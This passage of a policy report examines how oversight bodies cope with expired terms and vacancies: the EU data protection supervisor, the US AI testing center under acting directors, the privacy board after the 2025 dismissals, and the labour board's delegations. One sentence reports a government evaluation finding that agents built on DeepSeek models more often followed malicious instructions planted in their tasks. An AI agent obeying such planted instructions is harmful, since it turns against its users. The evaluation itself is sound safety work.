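There is no clear evidence that the EDPS became stricter or more lenient after December 2024. Wiewiórowski reported in *Annual Report 2025* (2026) that the office carried out six audits in 2025, one more than planned, and exceeded its targets for finishing investigations and complaints. Admissible complaints rose by 23%, and requests for advice on draft laws by almost half, to 145. These are the office's own figures, and the numbers of complaints and requests show how much work it received rather than how firmly it acted.

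The evidence from individual cases is mixed. In March 2024, before the holdover, the EDPS found that the Commission's use of Microsoft 365 broke data protection law. It closed the case in 2025, after the Commission had changed its contracts and technical safeguards. Regulators normally close a case once the breach has been put right, though a sceptic could see the closure as a favour to a powerful institution. The EDPS also audited the medical service of the European Parliament, one of the two institutions that would decide whether Wiewiórowski kept his job, and found shortcomings in how it handled sensitive health data.

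A better test would compare how severely the EDPS treated similar breaches before and after December 2024. Annual totals cannot show this difference, or which investigations a Supervisor with a secure term might have opened.

### What it may cost

The main concern about a long holdover is independence. During a Supervisor's term, only the Court of Justice can dismiss him, and only for serious misconduct or because he no longer meets the conditions for the job. During a holdover, Parliament and the Council can end his service at any time, without giving a reason, by agreeing on a successor. He supervises and advises both institutions. He also supervises the Commission, which drew up the list from which they choose.

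Some of this dependence would exist even without a holdover. Any Supervisor in a first term may want a second, which is a reason not to offend those who grant it. Normally this incentive should be strongest towards the end of the term and disappear once the reappointment is decided, but Wiewiórowski has been a candidate for at least two years. If the regulation allowed only a single, longer term, a Supervisor who stayed on would have no reappointment to hope for.

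Ulrich Kelber (2026), Germany's former federal data protection commissioner, criticised the delay in a Mastodon post on 8 October. He wrote that leaving the Supervisor as a caretaker for two years because Parliament and the Council could not agree was a way to damage an independent authority. He was glad that the law had limited his own time as a caretaker to six months.

A holdover also reduces the pressure to agree, because the EDPS keeps working even if the talks fail. The pressure is weaker on the Council, whose preferred candidate already holds the post. Every month of deadlock gives the governments what they wanted, while Parliament's committee waits. The slow pace of the talks after the summer of 2025 fits this explanation, but the two sides may simply have been unwilling to give way. An empty office does not guarantee agreement either. The US Merit Systems Protection Board went more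 than five years without a quorum.

### The German time limits

Kelber described the German rule correctly. Under section 12 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, a commissioner whose term has expired must stay on for up to six months if the president of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, asks. After that, the senior official in the commissioner's office takes over the commissioner's powers. The law therefore limits how long the commissioner can stay on while keeping the office able to act.

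Kelber's term ended in January 2024, and the governing coalition agreed on a successor, the law professor Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, that April, within the six-month limit. *Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider soll neue Datenschutzbeauftragte werden* (2024) reported that Kelber would have liked to continue. The limit may have helped, but the coalition had a majority in the Bundestag and could make the choice alone, whereas the EU needs agreement between two institutions that each have a veto.

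Saxony-Anhalt's experience is less encouraging. After its commissioner had stayed for years beyond his term, the state prescribed that, from 2021, any holdover would be limited to 12 months, after which the director of the commissioner's office would stand in. The old commissioner left on 31 December 2020, and the director took over the next day. When the Landtag's advisers wrote their opinion in April 2022, the director was still standing in and the Landtag had not filled the post.

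A stand-in's independence is open to question because parliament did not choose that person. The advisers accepted the arrangement partly because an elected commissioner had appointed the director, and partly because the director takes orders only from the commissioner, so nobody could give him orders while that post was empty.

If the EU had copied only the six-month limit, the EDPS would have been left without a head in June 2025, two months before the EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect and while its own AI Unit was still preparing for its new role. To avoid such a gap, the law would also need to name a stand-in. The office's secretary-general would be an obvious choice, but he would face the same doubts about legitimacy as the director in Saxony-Anhalt.

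### The delay of 2014 and the missing deputy

The EDPS had been through a shorter delay before. The second term of Peter Hustinx, the first Supervisor, ended in January 2014, and Giovanni Buttarelli succeeded him only on 4 December, almost 11 months later. That delay arose because the selection panel had decided that none of the candidates had the qualities required, so a new search could solve the problem. In 2025, by contrast, Parliament and the Council disagreed about which of four candidates to appoint, all of whom the Commission considered suitable. Another search might produce a compromise candidate, but it could just as easily lead to the same dispute over different people.

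In 2014 the office also had a deputy, the Assistant Supervisor, whom Parliament and the Council appointed alongside the Supervisor to replace him when he was absent. Buttarelli died on 20 August 2019, and Wiewiórowski, then Assistant Supervisor, took over for the rest of the term (European Parliament and Council of the EU, *Decision (EU) 2019/2071*, 2019). The 2018 regulation abolished the post of Assistant Supervisor once that term ended.

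A deputy can take over if the head of an authority dies or becomes too ill to work, which a holdover clause cannot cover. If either happened to Wiewiórowski, there would be no Assistant Supervisor to replace him, and Parliament and the Council would still have to agree on a successor. Having a deputy does not end a political dispute, however. In Greece, a deputy has run the national data protection authority since its president left in June 2025, and a vote on a new president failed as recently as 13 November 2026 (Dnews, in *Αρχή Προστασίας Δεδομένων*).

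## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and its acting directors

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main tester of advanced AI models, has no holdover rule like the EDPS's because no statute creates it or its directorship. It lost two directors between April and July 2026, and the head of its parent agency then became acting director.

### What the center does

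The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it and shifted its emphasis from safety towards standards and innovation, according to *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The center then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

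The center's scientists and engineers test unreleased models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI for vulnerabilities. They want to make it harder for hostile states to use AI to develop chemical or biological weapons, or to corrupt American models' training data, according to CNA's *Head of US AI safety agency resigns*. The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

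Developers give the center access to their models by agreement. It cannot require access, fine a company or stop a release, so the default rule is permissive. If the center stopped working, a developer could still release its next model on schedule, but without a government test.

NIST has had a statutory duty to support AI standards and measurement since 2021, and the center does part of that work. But Congress has not required the Commerce Department to keep a separate center or to give it a director. The center is therefore easy to reorganise, and no law governs who may lead it, for how long, or what happens when the post is empty.

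### From Burns to Raman

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director in April 2026 and lost the job within days. The Washington Post reported that officials had asked him to resign after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk. The Associated Press later described him as fired. The difference matters little in practice because the director has no protection against removal.

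Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, took over about a week after the Post's report. On 20 July the Commerce Department confirmed that he had resigned but gave no reason. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a department official indicated everyone had understood his appointment to be interim from the start. If so, the center had no permanent director after Burns left.

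The department named Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, as acting director of the center. Raman had been dean of engineering at Purdue University, and NIST (2026) had announced his Senate confirmation only two weeks earlier, on 6 July. He had reportedly already begun assessing candidates for the center, and the department expected to name someone within weeks.

Almost 16 weeks later, on 8 November, the center still had no permanent leader and the head of NIST was still acting director, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, an Associated Press article in La Nación. Raman probably still led the center in December, though there is no firm confirmation from that month.

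### What happened to the testing

There is no public evidence that the center stopped testing models in these months, but it did stop publishing its research. In August, members of Congress began asking why it no longer released its reports on the safety of particular AI systems.

Those reports had been useful to outsiders. In September 2025, for example, the center published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The center found that AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks than agents built on the American models it tested. A company choosing a model could use that result without knowing who ran the center.

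Without new reports, nobody outside the center can tell how many models it tested in the second half of 2026, or whether developers changed anything as a result. It is also impossible to say whether the changes of director did any damage. The reports stopped around the time Fall left, but the loss of other staff and the White House's growing interest in the center's work are just as plausible explanations. A permanent director might have stopped publishing too.

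NIST continued other work. On 27 July, a week after Fall's resignation became public, it launched the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that grades models on exclusive test data in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Grading performance is different from looking for dangerous capabilities, so the launch does not show that the center's safety testing kept its pace.

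A new director would still face the center's small budget and the difficulty of testing AI agents. Sayash Kapoor, who researches how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that there was still no standard process for testing how safely they act in the real world. For example, a simple test of an agent that has to book a flight checks whether it booked the right one, but an evaluator who doesn't examine every step may miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way.

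### A stand-in from the parent agency

The Commerce Department could install Raman immediately because the appointment needed no nomination or vote. He already had authority over the center's staff as head of NIST, and the Senate had just confirmed him for that larger job. Ireland similarly had a minister coordinate its AI regulators until the national AI office opened.

The arrangement has drawbacks. Raman also has to run an agency whose laboratories work on subjects ranging from atomic clocks to building safety, so he has less time for the center than a full-time director would. He may also hesitate to commit the center to long projects that a successor could drop. As with the EDPS's holdover, having somebody in charge reduces the pressure to make a permanent appointment, although here the administration can make one alone.

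It is less clear that a permanent director would be more independent. Burns was not an acting director, and he held the post for only days. Any director can lose the post as soon as the administration objects to them, so a permanent appointment would mainly bring more time and attention to the work.

### What the Federal Vacancies Reform Act would have required

The Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 limits acting officials only in executive branch posts that require Senate confirmation. It covers the directorship of NIST but not Raman's second job, leading the center, because the center's directorship does not require confirmation. The Act is still a useful comparison because it is the main American attempt to stop temporary appointments from lasting indefinitely.

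The Act applies when an officer dies, resigns or otherwise cannot do the job. Lawyers disagree about whether it also applies when the president dismisses an officer. The officer's "first assistant", usually the principal deputy, takes over automatically. The president may instead choose someone the Senate has confirmed for another post, or a senior employee of the same agency who worked there for at least 90 days in the year before the vacancy. With some exceptions, the nominee for the permanent job cannot also be the acting official.

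An acting official may normally serve for 210 days from the start of the vacancy. The limit is about 300 days for vacancies that exist when a new president takes office or arise in the following 60 days. An acting official may also serve while the Senate considers a nomination. If the nomination fails, another 210 days begin, and the same happens if a second nomination fails. A president who keeps nominating people can therefore extend an acting appointment well beyond a year. If the president nominates nobody before the time limit expires, only the head of the agency may then perform the duties that belong exclusively to the vacant post.

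If somebody performs those exclusive duties in breach of the Act, their actions have "no force or effect". The Act also forbids *ratification*, so a properly appointed official cannot make those actions valid by adopting them later. Several courts have applied these rules only to duties that the officer may not delegate. Since officers can delegate most of their duties, agencies often let someone continue the work after the time limit without calling that person the acting head.

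A federal court in Washington took a stricter view in *L.M.-M. v. Cuccinelli* (2020). The first Trump administration had created a deputy post at the US immigration service, given it to Ken Cuccinelli and then treated him as the first assistant to the vacant directorship. The court ruled that he had not lawfully become acting director. It set aside two directives that had given asylum seekers less time to consult a lawyer before their first interview.

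A November 2026 appointment illustrates the difference between covered and uncovered posts. Asianet Newsable's *Kirsten A. Davies Named Acting Head of Office of National Cyber Director* reports that the White House named Davies on 19 November, and that she could serve only in an acting capacity because the permanent post needs Senate confirmation. If the vacancy began that day, the 210 days would end in mid-June 2027 unless the president nominated someone.

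If Fall was only an interim director, as the Commerce official indicated, the vacancy began when Burns left in April. If the Act had also covered the center, the 210 days would have expired by late November at the latest, even though Raman had been acting director for only about four months. Trump would then have had to nominate a director or leave the title empty.

But the penalty would have had little effect, because the center has few duties, if any, that a law reserves for its director. A test that a company has agreed to is still legal even if the wrong person approved it, and the company can still read the results. The Act would have been more useful as a deadline for the administration than as protection against invalid decisions.

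### The June order and the unpublished framework

While the center was changing directors, the White House issued an executive order in June 2026 asking developers to submit new models for government review. The review is voluntary, and Stanciuc describes the order as slimmed down. Reports of the order do not mention a substitute reviewer in case the government's testers are unavailable. If they are unavailable, a developer can release its model without review, as it could if it had never volunteered.

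On 3 August the White House announced that it had completed a voluntary framework for these evaluations, but it did not disclose the document, the measures it would use or when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework tests the hacking abilities of advanced models, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). It was still secret in September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). The framework might specify who takes over if the center has no director, but the public and companies outside the arrangement could not check.

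Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others expect the connection to bring the center more attention and perhaps more money. Both could happen, and the secrecy makes interference harder to detect. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the country should not accept AI systems' outputs on "institutional faith" without evidence that others can verify.

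An informal reporting line can also make it unclear who is in charge during a vacancy. If the acting director and a White House official gave the staff conflicting instructions, Raman would have the formal authority, but the president can dismiss him too.

The Commerce Department can restrict an AI company without the center's help, regardless of who leads the center. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026) reports that in June the department temporarily imposed export restrictions that affected Anthropic, after a dispute involving the company's models and the Pentagon. But if the center is weak, officials may have less technical evidence when deciding whether to use this power.

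### The accord and the task force

On 29 September, leading AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, they agreed to have "independent auditors" assess whether their systems work as intended, and to try to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The accord also covers internal controls and a committee of each company's board.

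Auditors could take over some of the center's work, but a company can limit what its evaluators see or stop using them. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked what role remains for government testing if companies hire their own evaluators. One answer is that a government tester can compare several companies' models using the same tests and doesn't depend on them for income, though that argument is weaker while the center publishes nothing.

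Public accounts of the accord do not describe what happens if a company has no auditor or leaves its board committee empty. The administration has not said how it will check whether companies keep their promises. Since the accord is not legally binding, a vacancy would probably lead only to criticism.

On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The task force is meant to coordinate federal policy, and it reports to the president and his chief of staff. It had 120 days to write a report on the risks and opportunities of AI. If that period ran from the announcement, the report is due at the start of February 2027.

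The task force's reported charter gives Clayton three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the charter also suggests examining whether AI laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass their safeguards. Such a duty would be self-executing, so it would apply even while the center had no director.

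The task force could probably continue if Clayton left because it has three vice chairs, but no published rule determines which of them would lead it. It is also unclear whether the next intelligence director would inherit the chair or whether Trump gave it to Clayton personally. A vacancy would matter less on the task force than at the center because the task force only advises, and the president can name a replacement in a day.

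The choice of Clayton could still affect the center. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI* cites a Washington Post report that US intelligence agencies had wanted a greater role in evaluating advanced models. The center needs their expertise in cyberattacks and weapons. But Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice warned that treating model safety as a national security matter encourages secrecy and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Without a permanent director, the center may find it harder to keep its share of the work.

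### Proposals to write the center into law

Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House, criticised the task force for lacking a lasting strategy with authority from Congress. Members of both parties have tried to give the center a basis in statute. In 2024, Senate and House committees approved the Future of AI Innovation Act and the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, which would each have created an AI testing body at NIST. Neither became law before that Congress ended.

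Jay Obernolte, a California Republican and a sponsor of the House bill, has since called on Congress to make the center a permanent unit of NIST. Accounts of his proposal do not mention a rule for vacancies. The administration has also asked for legislation, but to define "super intelligence." The September order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition and matching changes to existing laws, according to The Tribune's *Trump forms Super Intelligence Force to cement US dominance in next-gen AI*.

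A statute that only made the center permanent would protect it from closure, but the department could still leave the directorship empty. If Congress also required the Senate to confirm the director, the Vacancies Act would limit who could serve as acting director and for how long. However, the Senate could then delay an appointment that the department can now make in a day.

Congress could instead let the commerce secretary choose the director, name the center's deputy as acting director when the post is vacant, and require a permanent appointment within a fixed period. To keep reports from stopping without explanation, it could also require the center to publish its evaluations, except for dangerous details. The requirement would also apply under an acting director.

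## The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board after the dismissals of 2025

Even a permanent statute may not protect an oversight body's members from dismissal. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), which examines how US counterterrorism programmes affect privacy, has had a statutory basis since 2004, and its members serve fixed terms. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed three of its four members by email. The fourth, Beth Williams, still appeared to be its only member in autumn 2026.

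### A board that can only report

Congress created the board after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and at first placed it inside the president's office, where its members served at his pleasure. The White House reportedly made more than 200 changes to the board's first annual report, and one member resigned over them. Congress made the board an independent agency in 2007, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025).

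The president nominates the board's five members and the Senate confirms them to six-year terms. No more than three may belong to the same party. Three members make a quorum, however many seats are empty. A member whose term has ended may stay until a successor arrives, for up to one year. The European Data Protection Supervisor has no such time limit.

The board can read classified records, advise the president and Congress, and publish reports. It must report to Congress at least twice a year. It cannot make rules, impose penalties or issue subpoenas. The agencies it reviews do not need its approval, so the default rule is permissive and their surveillance continues when the board has no quorum.

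During a gap, Congress and the public lose information they could hardly get elsewhere. In January 2014 a majority of the board concluded that the National Security Agency's bulk collection of telephone records lacked an adequate legal basis, and recommended ending it. Congress later passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which addressed most of the board's recommendations. Several appeals courts have relied on the board's reports, partly because many of the procedures for surveillance programmes are secret.

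### Earlier periods without a quorum

From March 2017 to September 2018 the board had only one member, a Republican. It then had about eight employees and could continue investigations already under way, according to The Intercept's *The Government's Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017). Disagreements between the parties had also held up appointments under Presidents Bush and Obama.

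The board lacked a quorum again in 2021 and 2022, when it had only two members, both Democrats. Federal News Network reported that 19 advocacy groups urged President Biden to fill the three empty seats because the board could not start new investigations or issue reports.

The holdover rule can postpone such a gap. Travis LeBlanc's first term ended in January 2022, and the Senate confirmed him for a second term that September, within the extra year the rule allowed him to serve.

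### The dismissals

On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration, a White House official emailed the board's three Democrats: LeBlanc, Edward Felten and the chair, Sharon Bradford Franklin. He asked them to resign within two days and warned that they would otherwise lose their positions. LeBlanc and Felten, both of whom Trump had nominated in his first term, did not resign. On 27 January the official confirmed, without giving a reason, that their positions had ended four days earlier. When LeBlanc asked for a copy of the president's order, the official replied that his email was the order.

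The dismissals brought forward a loss of quorum that might have happened anyway. Franklin was already serving her extra year and would have had to leave on 29 January. Felten's term ended the same day, but he could have stayed until January 2026. With LeBlanc and Williams, he would have kept the board at exactly three members for another year. After that, the board would have lost its quorum unless the president had nominated a new member and the Senate had confirmed the nominee.

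That year mattered because the board was preparing a report on Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Section 702 lets agencies such as the FBI and the National Security Agency collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant, and they sometimes collect Americans' messages too. Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April 2026 unless Congress renewed it. The dismissed members had also been studying facial recognition in aviation security.

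### The lawsuit

LeBlanc and Felten sued in February 2025. Their case is difficult because the statute does not say when the president may dismiss a member. Congress deleted the words "at the pleasure of the President" in 2007 but did not add removal protection.

Judge Reggie Walton ruled for them on 21 May. He accepted that the wording of the statute did not protect them, because courts treat a fixed term as a limit on how long an official may serve, not a guarantee of serving that long. But he inferred a protection from the board's structure and purpose. Congress had created a bipartisan expert board whose job often required it to criticise the president's agencies. Walton thought such a board could not work if the president could dismiss its members for any reason. He ordered the government to treat both men as members.

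The government appealed, and on 1 July the D.C. Circuit appeals court suspended Walton's order. The court expected the government to win, because officers of this rank normally serve at the president's pleasure unless a statute clearly provides otherwise. It also thought forcing a president to work with people he had dismissed would interfere with his control of the executive branch. The court refused a rehearing on 18 July and later put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*.

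The appeal resumed after that decision. In November 2026 the two men's lawyer told a panel of judges that Congress had shown its intention in 2007 by moving the board out of the president's office and deleting the clause (Mathur-Ashton, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*, 2026). Eleven members of Congress had made a similar argument in September 2025 (MLex, *President shouldn't be able to remove PCLOB members at will*, 2025). No ruling was reported in the weeks after the hearing.

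A court victory for LeBlanc and Felten would no longer restore the board's quorum. LeBlanc could return until his term ends on 29 January 2028, but the extra year Felten could serve after his term expired ended in January 2026. The board would then have two members, LeBlanc and Williams, and would still need a third, whom only the president can nominate.

### What one member and the staff may do

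On 23 October 2024, two weeks before the presidential election, the board still had a quorum and adopted new rules for periods without one. The rules are a form of delegation, and PCLOB's *Sub-Quorum Authorities and Operations When the Position of Chair is Vacant* (2024) sets them out in detail.

A remaining member may testify to Congress and advise it, the president and the agencies, but only in her own name. Staff may continue projects that the board opened while it had a quorum. They can request documents, interview officials and take public testimony. They can also publish the results as a "staff report" if every remaining member approves and the report makes clear that no quorum voted on it.

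While the board lacks a quorum, nobody may issue advice or a report on its behalf, or ask the attorney general for a subpoena. The staff must send Congress a short statement that the board has no quorum instead of the usual twice-yearly report. The board also cannot adopt official policies. In September 2025 it postponed a review of its own use of AI until it had a quorum again, according to PCLOB's *Statement on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

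The rules do not expressly forbid new projects, but they authorise staff to work only on existing ones. LeBlanc and Felten told the court that the board could neither start new oversight projects nor formally finish existing ones. The board's spokesman seemed to accept that it could not start new ones, telling The Record that the board looked forward to "moving ahead on additional projects formally" once it had new members.

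The rules become much stricter if the last member leaves. An acting director, normally the executive director, could manage the budget and employees, but staff could not publish advice or oversight reports. The president could not appoint temporary members under the Federal Vacancies Reform Act, which does not apply to the board. Williams may stay for at most a year after her term ends, unless the president and the Senate reappoint her.

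### What came out during the gap

The board's most important publication since the dismissals was a staff report on Section 702 in April 2026, less than three weeks before the law was due to expire. It found that Section 702 remained very valuable and that recent reforms had improved compliance. It also warned that the FBI might be missing threats by searching the collected data for information about Americans less often. Those searches fell from more than 57,000 in 2023 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026).

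In autumn 2026 the staff published a second report, on how the FBI ranks domestic terrorism threats. They credited the FBI with spending considerable time on the process but concluded that the process lacked rigour and had little influence on how the FBI used its resources.

PCLOB's *Events and Press* also lists a public forum in December 2025 on "debanking" (the closure of customers' accounts) and on how financial tools used against terrorism affect privacy. It is unclear whether the forum was part of a project the board opened before it lost its quorum. Most of the other entries are Williams's speeches, articles and meetings. In one article, she urged Congress to renew Section 702.

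The board has published no report in its own name during this period. Its list from December 2025 to autumn 2026 does not include the aviation study, though the study may have appeared earlier in 2025.

### Still at work, but for whom?

Williams told a conference in February 2025 that the board was "open for business" and had lacked a quorum several times before, according to The National (2025). The board's spokesman said it could continue its advice, oversight and current projects with its full staff. The government used the same argument against LeBlanc and Felten, saying that if the board could fulfil its mission without them, the court had no urgent reason to reinstate them.

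Critics do not accept the staff reports as a substitute. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology called the Section 702 report a "BethCLOB report". Kia Hamadanchy of the American Civil Liberties Union described it as the product of a single member hostile to civil liberties concerns. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, told people not to fall for it.

The staff are still working, as the spokesman said. They finished a substantial report before Congress had to decide on Section 702, although LeBlanc and Felten had told the court that the board's own report was unlikely to be ready in time. The report on the FBI also shows that Williams will approve some criticism of an agency, at least about how well a process works.

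But the staff's Section 702 report could not present majority and dissenting opinions, as a board report would have. In September 2023 the board's majority recommended that a court approve each search for information about an American. Williams and another Republican member disagreed and explained why in a separate statement, so Congress could read both opinions. By 2026 the majority had gone, and Williams, who had been in the minority on that question, decided alone whether the staff could publish a report.

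Walton had described this problem a year earlier. He pointed out that the rules let the remaining members restrict the staff's work by unanimous decision, so a sole member can do so alone. The statute also requires the board to tell Congress about minority views, but a board with one member has none. He acknowledged that the board had been in the same position in 2017 and 2018, but he considered it worse for a president to remove the members of the other party than for seats to stay empty.

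### What *Trump v. Slaughter* decided

When Walton ruled, the main precedent on removal protection was *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). In it, the Supreme Court allowed Congress to protect members of the Federal Trade Commission, a bipartisan group of experts, from dismissal without cause. Walton found that the privacy board closely resembled the commission of 1935, so he considered its members' protection constitutional.

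On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* in *Trump v. Slaughter*. It held that Congress may not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from removal at will, because they exercise executive power on the president's behalf. Courts are likely to reach the same result for commissions with similar powers.

*No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data-transfer redress mechanism*, by Christakis, Propp and Swire, explains that the decision left some protections against dismissal untouched. The Court did not decide whether Congress may protect the judges of specialised courts such as the Tax Court. It kept earlier rulings that allow protection for some "inferior officers", who rank below the heads of agencies. It also preserved the principle that a body which only investigates and gives Congress information to help it legislate does not exercise executive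 power, and may therefore be independent.

That last principle could help LeBlanc and Felten, because the privacy board cannot give orders to anybody and has advised both Congress and the president since 2007. But the board is part of the executive branch and advises the president on his own policies, which looks less like help for Congress.

The appeals court may never reach that issue, because it must first decide whether Congress protected the members from removal at all. *Slaughter* concerns only whether Congress is allowed to do so. In July 2025 the court thought the statute contained no such protection. *Slaughter* may have made Walton's reading harder to defend, because he had inferred the protection partly from the board's resemblance to the old Federal Trade Commission. But Congress rewrote the statute in 2007, when *Humphrey's Executor* was still good law, so lawmakers could reasonably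 have assumed that members of such a board would be protected.

There are proposals to write the US AI testing center into law. If the commerce secretary appointed its director, Congress might be able to use the exception for inferior officers to protect that person from dismissal without cause. But Walton described the exception as covering officers with limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority. A director who runs a testing programme and manages its staff might have too much authority to qualify.

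### How dismissal creates a gap

The board's earlier gaps arose because presidents and senators failed to fill seats, but in 2025 the president created one by dismissing members. He did this without asking the Senate, whose approval he would need to fill the seats again. The board had four members and needed three for a quorum, so two dismissals were enough to stop it from acting.

A holdover rule does not help against dismissal. Felten was about to begin his extra year when he lost his seat.

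The power to dismiss also lets a president choose who remains. If Trump had dismissed all four members, the staff could not have published any reports. Because he kept Williams, the board could still publish, but only with the approval of a member of his own party who had served in his first administration. There is no evidence that he planned this result, and Williams makes her own decisions. But she has no more protection from dismissal than her former colleagues had, so she would risk her position by approving a report that angered the White House.

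The limit on party membership is a weaker safeguard than it seems because it allows three members of one party, which is enough for a quorum. Trump could therefore nominate two more Republicans, and if the Senate confirmed them, the board would regain all its powers without any Democratic members.

A more flexible quorum rule would not solve the problem either. If the board needed only a majority of the members in office, Williams alone could issue reports in its name. The board could keep working, but it would be harder for readers to tell that only one person had approved its reports. Under the present rules, every staff report must at least state that no quorum voted on it.

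### The data agreement with the EU

The board's condition also matters to companies that move personal data from Europe to the United States. EU law lets them do this freely if the European Commission decides that the destination protects the data adequately. The EU's Court of Justice struck down two earlier such decisions for the United States, both times because of American surveillance. The current arrangement, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, relies on a 2022 executive order that limits surveillance and lets Europeans take complaints to a new Data Protection Review Court.

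The order encourages the privacy board to check each year how well this complaints system works, and the Commission uses the board's reports when it assesses American safeguards. But the board's rules prohibit it from issuing reports or advice on an executive order while it lacks a quorum. The staff could publish a review only if the board had opened it before January 2025.

Within days of the dismissals, a coalition of advocacy groups warned in a letter published by the Brennan Center (2025) that a weaker board made the framework more likely to fail in a European court. Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the Center for Democracy and Technology, said the board helped American companies move data around the world.

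The EU's General Court upheld the framework in *Latombe v Commission* (2025), and that judgment is now under appeal. But the court assessed American protection as it stood when the Commission adopted its decision in 2023, so it did not rule on the effect of the dismissals.

Christakis and his co-authors argue that *Slaughter* does not undermine the Data Protection Review Court. A Justice Department regulation, not an act of Congress, protects the court's judges, and *Slaughter* restricts only Congress. The executive branch must obey its own regulations until it properly repeals them. The argument is serious, but it concerns the court and does not show that the privacy board is independent. Peter Swire, one of the co-authors, has filed a brief supporting the board's independence, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Swire Submits Amicus Brief*.

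The Commission has continued to deal with the board. On 20 July 2026, three weeks after *Slaughter*, Commissioner Michael McGrath met Williams to discuss the board's role in the framework. Companies may keep using the framework until the Commission withdraws its decision or a court annuls it, so the default is permissive here too.

If the framework failed, companies' losses would depend on the reason. Many companies transfer data under standard contracts instead. Christakis and colleagues expect those contracts to survive if a court objects only to the way the Federal Trade Commission supervises companies. But the contracts rely on the same limits on surveillance as the framework, so they would be at risk if a court found those limits inadequate. The privacy board is responsible for checking surveillance, so its lack of a quorum could be a problem even for companies that do not use the framework.

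## Powers delegated before a quorum is lost: the US labour board and energy commission

The privacy board's staff could finish existing projects without a quorum but could not publish anything in the board's name. Two other US agencies, the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), have delegated much more. Each let other people make decisions that bind companies while it lacked a quorum. Courts have been examining the labour board's delegations since 2008. They rejected one that let two members act as the full board but upheld others that let officials handle cases subject to the board's later review.

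### A group of three that soon became two

The NLRB protects the right of most private-sector employees to form unions. Its regional offices run union elections and investigate charges that an employer or union has broken the law. The general counsel, whom the president appoints separately, prosecutes the charges that have merit. An administrative law judge hears each case, and the board makes the final decision. The board has five seats with five-year terms and a quorum of three. It has no holdover rule, so members must leave on the day their terms end.

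In December 2007 the board had four members and expected to lose two of them at the end of the year. Both held recess appointments, temporary appointments the president makes without Senate approval while the Senate is on a break. On 20 December the four members delegated to the general counsel the power to start and conduct lawsuits that normally need the board's approval, and delegated all the board's own powers to a group of three members: Wilma Liebman, Peter Schaumber and Peter Kirsanow.

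The board knew that Kirsanow would leave within days. The statute lets the board delegate its powers to "any group of three or more members" and makes two members a quorum of such a group. The board therefore expected Liebman and Schaumber to continue as the group's quorum, and a 2003 opinion from Justice Department lawyers supported the plan. According to the US Supreme Court's *New Process Steel, L. P. v. NLRB* (2010), the delegation took effect on 28 December and Kirsanow's appointment ended three days later, on 31 December.

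Liebman, a Democrat, and Schaumber, a Republican, then ran the board alone for 816 days, according to the NLRB's *Representation—Case Procedures* (2012), until President Obama made two recess appointments in March 2010. They could decide a case only when they agreed. The NLRB's *Two-Member Cases* lists 595 decisions from this period, on matters such as the dismissal of union supporters, disputed elections and employers' refusal to bargain.

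### Why two members were not enough

In September 2008 the two-member board of Liebman and Schaumber upheld two complaints of unfair labour practices against New Process Steel. The company argued that they had no authority to do so. In May 2009 one appeals court rejected its argument, and on the same day another accepted a similar argument from a different employer.

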